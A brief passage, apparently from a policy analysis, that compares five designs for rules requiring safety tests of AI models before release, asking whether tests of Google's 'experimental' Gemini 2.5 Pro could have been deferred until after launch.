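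Of the five designs, only the fixed interval could allow the required tests of the free "experimental" flagship to wait until after release. None of the five treats a model differently because it is called "experimental". If Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro thoroughly before release, a rule requiring those tests would have delayed the release very little.
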